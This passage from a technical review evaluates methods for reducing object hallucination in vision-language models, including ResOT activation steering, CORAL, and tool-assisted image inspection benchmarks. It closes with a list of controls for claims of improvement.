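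- InternVL3's score on the general test MMBench rose from 83.4% to 94.5%, which is a surprising gain for a method designed to reject poorly supported words.

Other researchers should repeat these tests before anyone relies on the results. CORAL also needs the model's word scores, so it doesn't work with commercial models that don't provide them.

### Moving the model's internal state

Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From Suppression to Repair*, change the model's internal activations while it writes. Their method, ResOT, starts from 5,000 COCO images, each with an accurate caption and one containing hallucinations. It records the activations for both kinds of caption and finds directions in which the hallucinated ones differ. Earlier methods deleted such components, but accurate captions use them too. ResOT instead moves each state to where it would lie in the accurate group. In one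 dimension, the target for a state z is

T(z) = m_A + (s_A / s_H)(z − m_H),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the accurate (A) and hallucinated (H) groups. If the hallucinated group has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the accurate group has 1 and 1, a state at 6 moves towards 1 + ½ × (6 − 4) = 2. The more the state resembles the hallucinated group, the further ResOT moves it.

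The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP, each with a language model of 7 billion parameters from 2023. The table adds estimates of hits, false alarms and sensitivity, calculated from the published averages over POPE's three sets:

| Model | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.2% → 86.1% | 87% → 89% | 19% → 16% | 2.0 → 2.2 |
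| mPLUG-Owl2 | 78.2% → 82.5% | 92% → 84% | 36% → 19% | 1.8 → 1.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 84.2% → 86.2% | 86% → 85% | 17% → 13% | 2.0 → 2.2 |

The largest gain in accuracy, for mPLUG-Owl2, came mostly from fewer "yes" answers. The smaller gains are more convincing. For LLaVA, hits rose and false alarms fell, and a change in the threshold for answering "yes" cannot produce both.

When models freely described COCO images, ResOT reduced the share of captions with an absent object from 51% to 29% for LLaVA, from 57% to 30% for mPLUG-Owl2 and from 46% to 40% for InstructBLIP. Zhao and colleagues cite higher BLEU-1 scores as a sign that quality didn't suffer. But BLEU-1 measures how many of a caption's words also appear in human captions, and COCO's human captions are short, so cutting a long caption can raise the score. The results on AMBER are better evidence. LLaVA's captions covered 48.2% of the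 real objects, compared with 48.7% before, while the share with a hallucination fell from 35% to 25%. On four tests of general ability, nine of twelve results improved, one stayed the same and two fell slightly. ResOT slowed LLaVA down by about a fifth.

### How widely the three methods were tested

| | SSAV | CORAL | ResOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for yes-or-no questions | standard POPE | standard POPE | standard POPE |
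| Models | three from 2023 | six open models, three of them from 2023 and three from 2024–2025 | three from 2023 |
| Free descriptions | CHAIR | CHAIR | CHAIR, AMBER and others |
| Ordinary tasks | none | MME, MMBench | MMMU, TextVQA, ScienceQA, MMBench, MM-Vet |

Correcting POPE's labels could raise or lower a method's score. RePOPE showed that some of the "yes" labels are wrong, so SSAV may have been right in some of the cases where it lost a hit by answering "no". The same errors inflate the scores of methods like VCD that push answers towards "yes".

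A bigger limitation is that none of the tests includes a leading model of 2026. A remedy that corrects LLaVA-1.5's frequent false alarms may have little to correct in a model that rarely makes them, and it could still turn right answers into wrong ones. SSAV's decline on the random set, where LLaVA already did well, suggests that this risk is real.

### Letting the model crop and measure

The strongest models already use image tools. Enlarging a region helps most when the encoder gives it too few tokens. In Gemma 3, where each token covers 56 × 56 pixels, a 28 × 28 pixel object fills a quarter of a token. If the model crops around the object and enlarges the crop eightfold in each dimension, the object fills 16 tokens. Cropping also removes a misleading background, along with any useful context.

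*VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tests models on 161 questions about scientific images, which they can inspect by running code. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all three runs. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest at 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 63%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored about the same, at 60% and 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

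In one question, models had to estimate the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, labelled 22, on a gel. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image fourfold and gave the right range, 40–50 kDa (kilodaltons), in six turns. Sonnet also got it right, in 18 turns, by measuring the reference bands and calculating the spot's position. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times over 27 turns and answered 50–70 kDa. It seems to have measured the printed number "22" instead of the spot. According to Sonnet's measurements, the number lies at about 53 kDa and the spot at 48.7, 13 pixels apart. If Grok was measuring the number, repeating the check couldn't correct its answer.

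Tools also don't guarantee consistent answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% in all three runs.

These comparisons don't measure the effect of the tools, because the models differ in many other ways. A model may also make more tool calls because it finds the image harder to read. A fairer test would run one model with different limits on the number of calls. Still, an earlier test by Scale AI, which Scale Labs says had a limit of 20 calls per task, had similar results. Visual perception caused 71–82% of the mistakes in the three models it analysed, even with tools. o3 made 16,116 calls but did worse than GPT-5, which made 10,212. Like the extra reasoning in Humanity's First Exam, extra inspection helps only if the model looks at the right evidence and reads it correctly.

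### Controls for a claim of improvement

Yin and colleagues recommend accounting for the decoding method, checking for one-sided shifts and reporting right answers that a remedy spoils. The results above suggest a slightly longer list:

1. Compare the remedy with greedy decoding on the same model, with the same prompt and length limit.
2. Report hits and false alarms separately, and compare them with those of the untreated model after moving its threshold to give the same share of "yes" answers.
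3. Replace the remedy's signal with a constant, random noise or an equal number of random deletions.
4. Count the right answers it spoils as well as the wrong ones it fixes.
5. Use corrected labels, and test on images from a different source than those used to tune the remedy.
6. For free descriptions, compare errors at equal coverage of the real objects.
7. Include a strong current model and ordinary tasks.
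8. For image tools, run the same model with and without them and report the cost.
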